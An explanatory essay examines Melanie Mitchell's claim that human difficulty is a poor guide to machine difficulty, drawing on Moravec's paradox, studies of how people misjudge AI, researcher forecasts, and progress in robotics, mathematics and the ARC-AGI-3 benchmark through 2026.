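# Melanie Mitchell's fallacy "easy things are easy and hard things are hard"

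## What Mitchell argued in 2021

In 2021, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave the name "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" to an assumption about artificial intelligence (AI) that she considers false. The assumption is that a task's difficulty for people indicates its difficulty for machines, so computers will soon do what we find easy and take longer to do what we find hard. Mitchell's own view is closer to the opposite, which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had summarized decades earlier as "easy things are hard".

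This assumption is the second of four fallacies that Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames for a cycle as old as the field. Researchers announce a breakthrough and predict human-level machines within a generation, governments and companies invest heavily, progress stalls, and funding disappears in what people in the field call an "AI winter". In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Instead, the field went through two winters, the first in the 1970s and the second at the end of the 1980s. Mitchell opens with a more recent case, the self-driving cars that several manufacturers and many journalists had promised for 2020. She also cites a 1984 warning by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who imagined funding for the whole field collapsing because autonomous vehicles had failed to appear.

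Mitchell argues that well-informed people keep making this mistake because they have poor intuitions about intelligence. The first fallacy she describes is seeing every success on a narrow task as a step along a continuum that ends in general intelligence. The third is describing programs with words for human abilities, such as "reading" or "understanding", and then taking those words literally. The fourth is assuming that intelligence is entirely in the brain and does not depend in any essential way on the body.

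### Her evidence for the second fallacy

Minsky used the phrase "Easy Things Are Hard" as a section heading in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). There he recalls how he and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s, tried to get a robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera to build with children's blocks. They and their students needed several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks, others recognised the hand, and others checked by touch that a block was where it appeared to be. The researchers even had to explain to the machine that it should not take a block from the bottom of a tower to put on top. Minsky concluded from this work that many everyday problems are far more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

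Mitchell generalises this into two lists. The first contains things people do "without much thought" that have proved hardest for machines: looking at the world and making sense of it, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. The second contains things that have been relatively easier for machines: solving complex mathematical problems, mastering chess and Go, and translating sentences between hundreds of languages. Both lists date from mid-2021, before ChatGPT, and reflect what engineers had and had not managed by then.

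The lists mix different kinds of human difficulty. Walking down the sidewalk is easy in that it feels effortless. Translating between hundreds of languages is hard because nobody can learn that many, though bilingual people may translate fluently between two. Chess is hard in that few people ever play it well, though moving the pieces is easy. Mitchell does not discuss these differences, which do little harm to her examples but matter a good deal to anyone who wants to test the claim on new ones.

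Mitchell calls the pattern a form of Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He explained the difference by arguing that evolution has had vastly longer to work on perception and mobility. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that when laboratories first attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed altogether.

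Mitchell applies Moravec's 1988 sentence more broadly than he wrote it. His sentence covers only seeing and moving, but her list of hard things includes conversation. In the slides for a January 2022 lecture with the same title as the paper, she quoted his sentence and added "and common sense!" after it. Her extension may well be fair, but evidence about robots does not automatically support it.

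The next three examples are meant to show that experts hold the belief. The oldest is a remark by Simon, which Mitchell takes from a book by Douglas Hofstadter, that everything of interest in cognition happens above the level of 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. Mitchell reads this as permission to ignore unconscious perception, and she sees the same attitude in most of symbolic AI, whose programs used explicit symbols to reason about input that people had already perceived for them. Simon's remark is about what deserves study and makes no forecast, but someone who finds nothing of interest in the first tenth of a second could easily leave it out when estimating how much work remains.

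Mitchell's second example contains a forecast by Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu. He gave business readers the rule that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Mitchell says this vastly underestimates the complexity of unconscious perception and thought. Taken by itself, the rule deserves the criticism, since getting a joke or noticing that a friend is upset also takes less than a second.

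Ng's original statement is more guarded than the quotation suggests. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) presents it as a "rule of thumb" for one technique, supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response. He says that human intelligence does much more than this and that there is no clear path yet to higher levels of machine intelligence. He also says that the technique needs a lot of data, such as tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser. He makes no claim about tasks that take longer than a second. However, one of his examples of work "ripe for automation" is deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, which is close to the problem that opens Mitchell's paper.

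Mitchell calls her third example subtler. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described Go as among "the most challenging of domains" after their programs had beaten the best human players. Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" and answers that it is perhaps challenging for humans.

DeepMind's researchers had answered her question in two ways. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) uses the phrase she quotes in its conclusion, but its introduction speaks of the most challenging domains "in terms of human intellect", which confirms her suspicion that they meant difficulty for humans. However, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had called Go the most challenging of the classic games "for artificial intelligence", because of its enormous search space and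 the difficulty of evaluating positions. This claim is about difficulty for machines, and it rests on properties of the game rather than on how hard people find it. So the DeepMind team did not simply mistake one kind of difficulty for the other. Mitchell can fairly object to the step from "the most challenging of classic games" to the most challenging of domains, which the team took without mentioning the many domains that are not games.

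Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus to show what such a ranking leaves out. She reports him as pointing out that some domains, including games such as charades, are easy for humans but much more challenging than Go for AI systems. This is stronger than what he wrote. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) says that Go is challenging "in some ways, but not all", and that other games are challenging in other ways. The strategy game Civilization requires decisions under uncertainty, Diplomacy requires building coalitions, and charades requires acting skills, linguistic skills and theory of mind (a grasp of what other people know and intend). He does not say that any of these games is easy for people, nor does he rank them above Go in difficulty. He was arguing against the idea that a method that had mastered Go would master everything else. The comparison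 between charades and Go is Mitchell's own, and it was reasonable in 2021.

### The inference in steps

Mitchell never lays the faulty reasoning out as an argument. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. People do this task without effort.
2. So the task takes little computation.
3. So a machine will do it soon.

The matching argument for hard tasks is that if people struggle with a task, it must take a lot of computation, so machines will manage it late, and once they do, the rest must soon follow.

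People are, in Mitchell's words, "largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes", so the absence of felt effort tells them little about how much processing took place. In charades, for example, a guest waves her arms and somebody shouts the name of a film. The guesser has had to recognise a body in motion, work out which features of the motion are meant to mean something, and consider what this particular friend would expect this particular audience to know. Yet nobody feels that they have done anything difficult. A believer in the second fallacy would take this as evidence that little processing took place, and conclude that a program to do the same would be a modest project.

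Conversely, Go is so hard for people that professionals devote their lives to it, but this doesn't mean that a machine that plays it well has most of the abilities that make up intelligence. Go has properties that help a machine and don't affect how hard the game feels to people. Both players see the whole board, the rules are few and exact, and a program can tell without human help who has won. Silver and colleagues could therefore let AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of their program, play 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A program has no comparable way to practise charades. Marcus adds that the designers had built the rules and a method of searching through possible moves into AlphaGo Zero from the start.

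The move from the second step to the third is also shaky, though Mitchell does not discuss it separately. A task that takes very little computation might still not be automated for decades, because nobody knows how to write the program or where to get the examples. Tasks that need a lot of computation can also be automated early because computation is cheap. Ng's rule goes from quick human performance to early automation, as the fallacy does, but nothing in his article depends on the middle step. He was counting on large collections of labelled examples, and it did not much matter to him whether the task was computationally simple.

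### Three claims that need separating

Mitchell's discussion of the second fallacy takes up about a page, and in it she moves between three different claims.

The weakest claim is that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), summarises a talk Mitchell gave that March. It describes the fallacy as assuming that what is subjectively hard for people is hard in some objective sense, and likewise for what is easy. In Go, for example, human beginners learn very early about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero surprised its developers by mastering them only late in its training, after much that people find more advanced.

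A stronger claim is that the order is reversed, so that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. Mitchell's two lists and Minsky's phrase both suggest this, although she softens it with "often" and "relatively". Taken strictly, this conflicts with the claim that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty. Suppose we ranked a hundred tasks by difficulty for people and again by difficulty for machines. The second fallacy amounts to expecting a strong positive correlation between the rankings. Unreliability means the correlation is weak or absent, whereas reversal means it is negative. If the reversal were perfect, human difficulty would be an excellent guide, because we could get the machine ranking by reversing the human one.

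Later writers also switch between the unreliability claim and the reversal claim. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, begins with the unreliability claim, saying that difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI. He then illustrates it with a reversal, in which computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), attacks the reversal claim, saying that nobody has tested it and that it cannot predict which tasks will be easy or hard for AI. Someone who claims only that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to AI difficulty can agree with both criticisms.

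The remaining claim, the one in Mitchell's title, is that forecasts err towards optimism. It does not follow from either of the others. If human difficulty is merely an unreliable guide, forecasts based on it will err in both directions. Even if the reversal were complete, a forecaster who commits the second fallacy would be too optimistic about charades and too pessimistic about Go, because he expects machines to struggle with whatever people find hard. General overconfidence follows only if what still separates machines from human-level intelligence consists mostly of things that people find easy. Mitchell believes this, and in her conclusion she treats common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people that infants begin to acquire, as the main thing missing from AI. But this premise is about the technology in 2021, and it could become false even if human difficulty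 remained just as poor a guide.

One of Mitchell's closing questions is how to assess the difficulty of a particular domain for AI compared with humans. In her 2022 lecture slides, she attaches a shorter version of this question to the second fallacy. She proposes no method, and writes only that progress will require a better vocabulary for what machines can do and a better scientific understanding of intelligence.

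## Why felt difficulty misleads

### Do people reason this way?

Mitchell's evidence that anyone holds the second fallacy is a few remarks by eminent researchers. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) looked for it in ordinary people. They call it "human projection", which means predicting how well an AI will do a task from the features that predict how well humans will do it.

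One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured human difficulty as the share of adults in an online sample who got a problem wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) got 82% of the problems right, against 67% for the adults, and its errors did not correlate with human difficulty. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems that almost everybody could solve and roughly a fifth of those that hardly anybody could.

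The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant attempted ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had solved each one. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' confidence that a person would solve it dropped by about 6.5 points, and their confidence that ChatGPT would solve it dropped by about 3.2 points. They gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. It actually solved about 80% of both, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

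The gentler slope for ChatGPT may largely reflect a belief that computers are good at mathematics, rather than a partial correction for its being a machine. People who think a solver is very able expect it to fail rarely, even on hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among participants who predicted a person's results, the most optimistic tenth produced a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

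### Easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied what people conclude from a single answer. They assume that people, like the designers of school tests, think each solver has one level of ability and each problem has one level of difficulty. Suppose an able pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 15%. A correct answer to an easy problem hardly tells the two apart, but the able pupil is four times as likely to get a hard one right. A wrong answer is more informative on an easy problem, because the weak pupil is four times as likely to fail it but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

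This is sound reasoning about pupils. It goes wrong when people apply it to a machine and use the wrong difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × machine difficulty,

where λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 0 people judge the machine by what is hard for the machine, and at λ = 1 entirely by what is hard for people.

To test this, they had participants predict ChatGPT's result on one hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, and let them revise the prediction. Confidence rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and it fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The researchers estimated that a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised confidence about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that 7% fail. The corresponding difference for failures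 was about 5 points. These differences were unwarranted because ChatGPT's success did not depend on how hard people found the problem.

Someone who reasons like this will struggle to discover that a machine is better than people at one kind of task and worse at another. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, a person who projects fully never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task. If the AI beats people at one kind, that person concludes it has more ability and so must beat them at the other too.

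Their delegation experiment used easy problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and hard ones, which they solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give it only the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice decisions, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then chose who would solve a final batch. One group of 59 dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Another group of 58 dealt with an AI presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, including the easy problems that people did better, compared with 15% in the black box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group.

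The groups were small, and the second result is less secure than the first. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced over-adoption but did not increase the number of best choices. The researchers suspect that many of those participants had not realised which problems were hard for people, so for the later sample they described the problems as "grade school" and "high school" level.

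Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar outside mathematics, with 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or hoping for one. They showed the participants real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked for the best brand of car seat, for instance, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Participants who saw the less humanlike kind of mistake lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. They were projecting a human sense of which texts are similar, rather than of which tasks are difficult.

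Dreyfuss and Raux's finding is about people, and they do not present the errors of ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, as typical of AI. They also decline to call projection a bias, since a user who knows nothing about how a system works may do well to start from how a person would perform. How much harm projection does depends on how much the difficulty of the tasks at hand differs between machines and people.

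### Later experiments

The closest later test gave a weaker result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid money to use the tool. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did. They also lowered bids among people who rarely or never follow news and stories about AI, at least when the tool had failed five times.

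This is more consistent with Dreyfuss and Raux than it may seem. Anyone who saw the tool fail on the simple diagrams also saw it succeed on the complex ones. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the tool would judge it more harshly for the failures but give it extra credit for the successes. In the Rasch model, the simplest formula that testers use to estimate ability, these two effects cancel exactly because the estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one answer, so they had no second result to offset the first.

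In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences across 79 kinds of task, collecting almost 19,000 judgements about whether a model's answer to one question changes what people expect of it on another. For most random pairs of questions, it changed nothing. When people did generalise, their patterns were regular enough for a program to predict. The researchers used these patterns to estimate which questions people would hand to each model. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on those questions, because a short exchange had made people overconfident. The study did not isolate the effect of human difficulty, but it supports the broader point that people carry over expectations that do not fit the machine.

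### Do experts do it too?

All these participants were members of the public. A 2021 blog post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts Moravec's paradox but argues that machine-learning researchers have already absorbed it, so it has little bearing on current debates about general AI. Mitchell had partly conceded this in her paper, writing that the four fallacies are well known in the field but still affect experts' assumptions. Experiments on lay people cannot settle whether they do, because specialists who make forecasts may reason quite differently. The experiments do show how users, and perhaps managers or voters, are likely to judge AI.

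*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts that 352 machine-learning researchers made in 2016. The median estimate, which varied with the region where respondents had studied, was 10 to 13 years for automating truck driving, 31 to 46 for surgery and 80 to 124 for AI research. In a post about the same survey, Grace (2017) lists the four tasks that respondents did not expect AI to do within ten years, however the question was asked: translating an unknown language with something like a Rosetta Stone, proving publishable theorems, doing well in the Putnam mathematics contest and writing a bestseller. Few people can do any of these. The survey also asked about folding laundry, which is not one of the four.

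The order had changed little by 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The respondents expected machines to be able to fold laundry within 10 years, wire a new house within 17, prove publishable theorems within 22 and solve famous open problems in mathematics within 27. When they named occupations they thought would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

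The late date for wiring a house suggests that respondents had not forgotten how hard physical work is for robots. The rest of their order looks more like human difficulty than its reverse, so it is doubtful that the field had fully absorbed the point. But the order does not prove that respondents committed the second fallacy. Machines were poor at research mathematics in 2016 and 2023, and a forecaster could have predicted a late date for theorems for that reason alone. People may also find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job.

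### Awareness, evolution and data

The effort a task takes us is a poor guide to how hard it is to program. Mitchell adopts Minsky's explanation that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". This lack of awareness also hampers programmers, who cannot write down steps that nobody has noticed. Long multiplication is easy to program because we already do it in explicit steps.

This explains the illusion well, but it accounts for a machine's difficulty with a task only when people write the program by hand. A neural network can learn to recognise faces from examples, even if its designers don't know how they recognise faces themselves.

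Moravec explained the difference by the history of the skills themselves. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought". He believed that abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old and that we are still bad at it. On this view, "human level" is a much higher standard in some tasks than in others. Matching people at walking is hard for a robot because people walk extremely well, while beating them at chess is easier for a program because people play chess badly.

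Erdil thinks this is on the right track but that age alone is not enough. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that a skill must have mattered to survival and reproduction for all that time, as seeing and moving did. Communicating well brought little advantage to an animal whose companions communicated badly, so there was little selection pressure to improve it until human culture took off.

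Erdil also changes the account of what evolution passed on. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome, with its 3 billion base pairs, holds less than a gigabyte. That is too little to contain the finished network, so the genome cannot store Moravec's billion years of experience as detailed knowledge. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's general layout, basic instincts and way of learning, and that each person learns the rest. He estimates that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain does and far more data. He infers that the brain must have better algorithms where people still do better, and he expects to find those mainly in the skills that were under the strongest natural selection.

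Erdil also explains the illusion differently from Minsky. People differ little in the skills that natural selection has improved most, and we tend to call a task easy when people differ little in how well they do it. Walking seems easy because almost everybody walks well, while chess seems hard because champions play far better than average players. Erdil therefore suggests that a wide gap between average and best performers, after equal training, is a sign that machines will master a task early.

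Erdil admits that this doesn't always work, since people also differ little at tasks that are simply easy, such as noughts and crosses, which computers play perfectly. He believes that brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, and that natural selection has obscured a real correlation between human and machine difficulty. If he is right, how hard people find a task could still be a fair guide to how hard it is for machines, among tasks that selection has hardly affected.

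*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that language models learn from what people write, and nobody writes down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan. Everyone already knows how, and nobody could put it into words anyway. Minsky's point therefore applies to machines that learn, because we don't record what we are unaware of doing, and it is then missing from the training data. But this gap can close once somebody collects the data, as the company has begun to do for its own robots.

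### Narayanan's objection

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan rejects the evolutionary explanation. He thinks researchers notice the paradox mainly because of the tasks they choose. He also argues that reasoning was never easy for machines in general. When Moravec called reasoning easy for computers, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well in small worlds with complete rules but failed in the real world, where reasoning takes common sense, which even believers in the paradox consider hard for machines.

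Narayanan speculates that the mistake lies in treating reasoning as a separate layer. Moravec himself said that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it. If so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that knowledge. Language models are evidence against a strong version of this idea, since they reason about many subjects without having seen or moved anything, although they learned to do so from people who had.

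His alternative, which does not involve biology, is that a task's difficulty for a machine depends on whether the domain is closed, with fixed rules, or open, and on whether the machine can get quick and accurate feedback, as it can in chess or Go. A program that writes millions of legal arguments has no comparable way to learn which of them are good. In medicine, a machine also cannot use reasoning to make up for what medical science has not yet discovered.

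### Chess, conversation and a shirt

The table shows what each explanation predicts for three tasks. "Early" and "late" refer to when engineers would build a machine that performs the task about as well as a person.

| Explanation | Chess | Conversation | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | Early | Late, if people write the program by hand | Late, if people write the program by hand |
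| Age of the skill | Early | Unclear | Late |
| Selection pressure | Early | After chess, before the shirt | Late |
| Available data | Early | Early, once the web is full of text | Late, until somebody records the movements |
| Closed or open domain | Early | Late | Late |

All five explanations fit both chess and the shirt. Shirts are recent, but grasping and handling things is ancient, and cloth can crumple in endless ways. These two standard examples of the paradox therefore don't help in choosing between the explanations.

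Moravec's and Erdil's explanations differ on conversation, which Mitchell listed in 2021 among the hardest things for machines. Erdil's implies that machines would master it fairly early, because language is recent in evolutionary terms, and he remarks that it is no surprise that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. But he wrote this in December 2024, when that order was already known. Moravec's explanation could have supported either answer, since language is recent but conversation also relies on much older abilities, such as reading another person's mood. Mitchell cited Moravec and still expected conversation to be hard. Because his explanation is so flexible, it deserves little credit for fitting the result afterwards.

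The lack-of-awareness explanation fits less well. People know no more than they did in 2021 about how they hold a conversation, yet machines now do it fluently. This is also a problem for Narayanan's distinction if conversation just means fluent talk, which is as open a domain as any. He could reply that giving reliable advice is a different and harder task. The data explanation fits best, though it too came after the fact.

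Comparing vision with grasping helps to separate the effect of data from that of evolution. Seeing is as old as grasping, and natural selection shaped both extensively. Yet machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012, when, as Narayanan points out, researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips, using ideas mostly from the 1980s. By then the web had plenty of photographs but no comparable store of recorded hand movements. This fits Erdil's view, because he also expects machines to do well wherever they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Evolution may then explain why a child needs so few examples to learn to see or grasp, while the supply of examples has more to do with which skill machines acquire first.

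## How the claim has fared since large language models

### Conversation and mathematics

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Mitchell counted conversation among "the hardest challenges for machines". ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and then train further to converse, reason and act. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell wrote that AI can converse "on seemingly any topic". She doubts that these systems understand language as people do, but her 2021 example concerned what engineers could get machines to do, and by that measure conversation is no longer hard.

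Mathematics was on her other list, of things that are hard for people and relatively easier for machines. In 2021 this was true of calculation and algebra but hardly of finding new proofs, and now it is true of proofs too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, some collection of closed loops runs along every link exactly twice.

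AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to fold laundry long before they proved publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. For these two tasks, reversing the order of difficulty for humans would have given a better forecast than the experts did.

### Charades

Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the abilities charades requires were "far beyond anything AI can accomplish today". Language models now have one of the three that Marcus had listed, linguistic skill, just as they can now hold a conversation. They also answer many written questions that call for theory of mind, though they still miss some that almost everybody gets right.

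Written questions don't test acting, however. A fair test would have a machine both mime and guess with strangers, and success on written questions is weak evidence of how well it would do. Two of the three skills, taken separately, are no longer "far beyond" machines, but that doesn't show that machines can play charades well.

### Moving among people

Mitchell's third example, walking down a crowded sidewalk, is closer to being solved than household work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rate navigation as the most mature skill of autonomous robots. Wheeled robots deliver restaurant food along public streets in parts of Japan, and others carry loads between hospital floors. The delivery robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

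Mitchell's paper opens with the absence of self-driving cars in 2020, but they now carry paying passengers. Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, considers them much safer than human drivers. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a Scientific American interview, the roboticist Benjie Holson recalls that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

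Most of these machines roll, whereas Mitchell wrote about walking. Legged robots have improved too. Reuters reported from the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that humanoid robots were outperforming human record holders, but running on a track doesn't test whether a robot can avoid pedestrians.

Rivière and Denain explain why robots could navigate before they could handle objects. Small errors rarely cause a failure in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and what a robot learns about it in simulation carries over better to the real world. People find both tasks effortless, so the gap between them for robots supports the claim that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the order is reversed,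 because people find the two tasks equally easy.

### Household work

In September 2025, Holson set roboticists fifteen household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with bronze, silver and gold medals in each of five events. He was disappointed by robot kickboxing and wanted to see robots do chores. The tasks included making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Holson filmed himself doing the tasks, and a robot could take up to ten times as long as he had. It had to work without human control, and the video had to be uncut and at normal speed.

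Physical Intelligence published its attempt that December. The company trained its existing robot model further on each task, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. Scientific American credits it with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company shows eleven but does not count one of them, peeling an orange, because its robot used a tool, which the rules forbid. The average success rate was 52%, and the robots got 72% of the way through a task on average. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks. That model, which had previously learned from images and text but not from robots, never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average.

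Accounts differ on how surprising this was. The fifteen years mentioned in the magazine's headline matter was Holson's old estimate for home robots in general, which he has since cut to "at least six". In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson writes that robots completed nearly all the challenge's tasks in three months, "about a year and three months faster than I expected". He had put one task, hanging up a man's dress shirt, three to ten years away. Nobody had claimed that medal when he wrote his follow-up. The gripper on Physical Intelligence's robot is too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

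Holson has since set harder tasks, such as separating an egg and putting on a duvet cover. He thinks robots now have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Moravec's 1988 comparison was with a one-year-old.

A success rate of 52% is far too low for a household appliance, and the robots had practised each task. Holson warns that they might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Rivière and Denain likewise regard transfer to new objects and places as the main obstacle. In February 2026 they judged that folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were close to practical use, cleaning a kitchen was well short of it, and cooking was at an early stage of research.

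*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a September 2026 result on transfer. The company Figure put its humanoid robots into 30 homes where they had never trained, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained the same way but without Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. Both this comparison and Physical Intelligence's fit the view that robots were late to household work largely because the data were missing, since the new data helped the robots without changing how easy the chores are for people.

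Humanoid robots are also now cleaning homes commercially, through a San Francisco company described in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026). But experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years, and Roberts, a professor of robotics in Queensland, sees "a very long way to go" before humanoids help with everyday tasks at home. The claim that easy things are hard has held up best for household work. Even so, the difficulty has shifted from stacking blocks at all, as in Minsky's laboratory, to working reliably in unfamiliar homes.

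### ARC-AGI-3

The robot results don't show whether tasks that are easy for people are still hard for AI when no body is involved. Chollet (2026) introduced a relevant benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goal. Players have to experiment, work out what counts as winning and apply what they learn to harder levels. The games involve no language or outside knowledge.

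The designers calibrated the games on people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants came from the general public and attended 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had a single attempt at each. People were able to solve every game, though individual participants did not necessarily solve them all. Leading AI systems scored 0.26% when ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the benchmark, launched it in March.

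The low scores puzzled OpenAI's researchers, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. Their surprise resembles the fallacy Mitchell criticises, since they expected a system that does very hard things to manage easy ones. In July they reported that two settings had tripled the score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed the record when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

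The next model scored much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports a score of 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. On an adapted setup, which preserves the model's reasoning as OpenAI's settings do, it scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on the adapted one. Smaller models can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the accompanying competition.

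Which setup is fair depends on what the test is for. According to The Decoder, Chollet's position is that ordinary people solve the games without special help, so a general intelligence should not need any. The counterargument is that people normally keep their train of thought between moves, and someone who lost it after every move and had only a notepad would probably play worse. The dispute matters less than it did in July, because scores on the standard setup alone rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months.

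As late as mid-2026, ARC Prize still described the games as easy for humans and hard for AI. People find them just as easy now, but the games became easier for machines so quickly that this description seems to have held for only a few months in 2026.

### Does human difficulty predict anything?

ARC Prize states that its tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human abilities. It therefore looks for tasks that people can do and machines can't. Narayanan thinks that the whole field selects its examples in a similar way, and that this is why Moravec's paradox seems true. He sorts tasks into four groups:

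| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks that are hard for both see so little progress that few researchers discuss them. Tasks that are easy only for people attract attention because people prove that they are possible, as do tasks that are easy only for machines, because the machines are useful. If we look only at these last two groups, human and machine difficulty will appear to be opposites.

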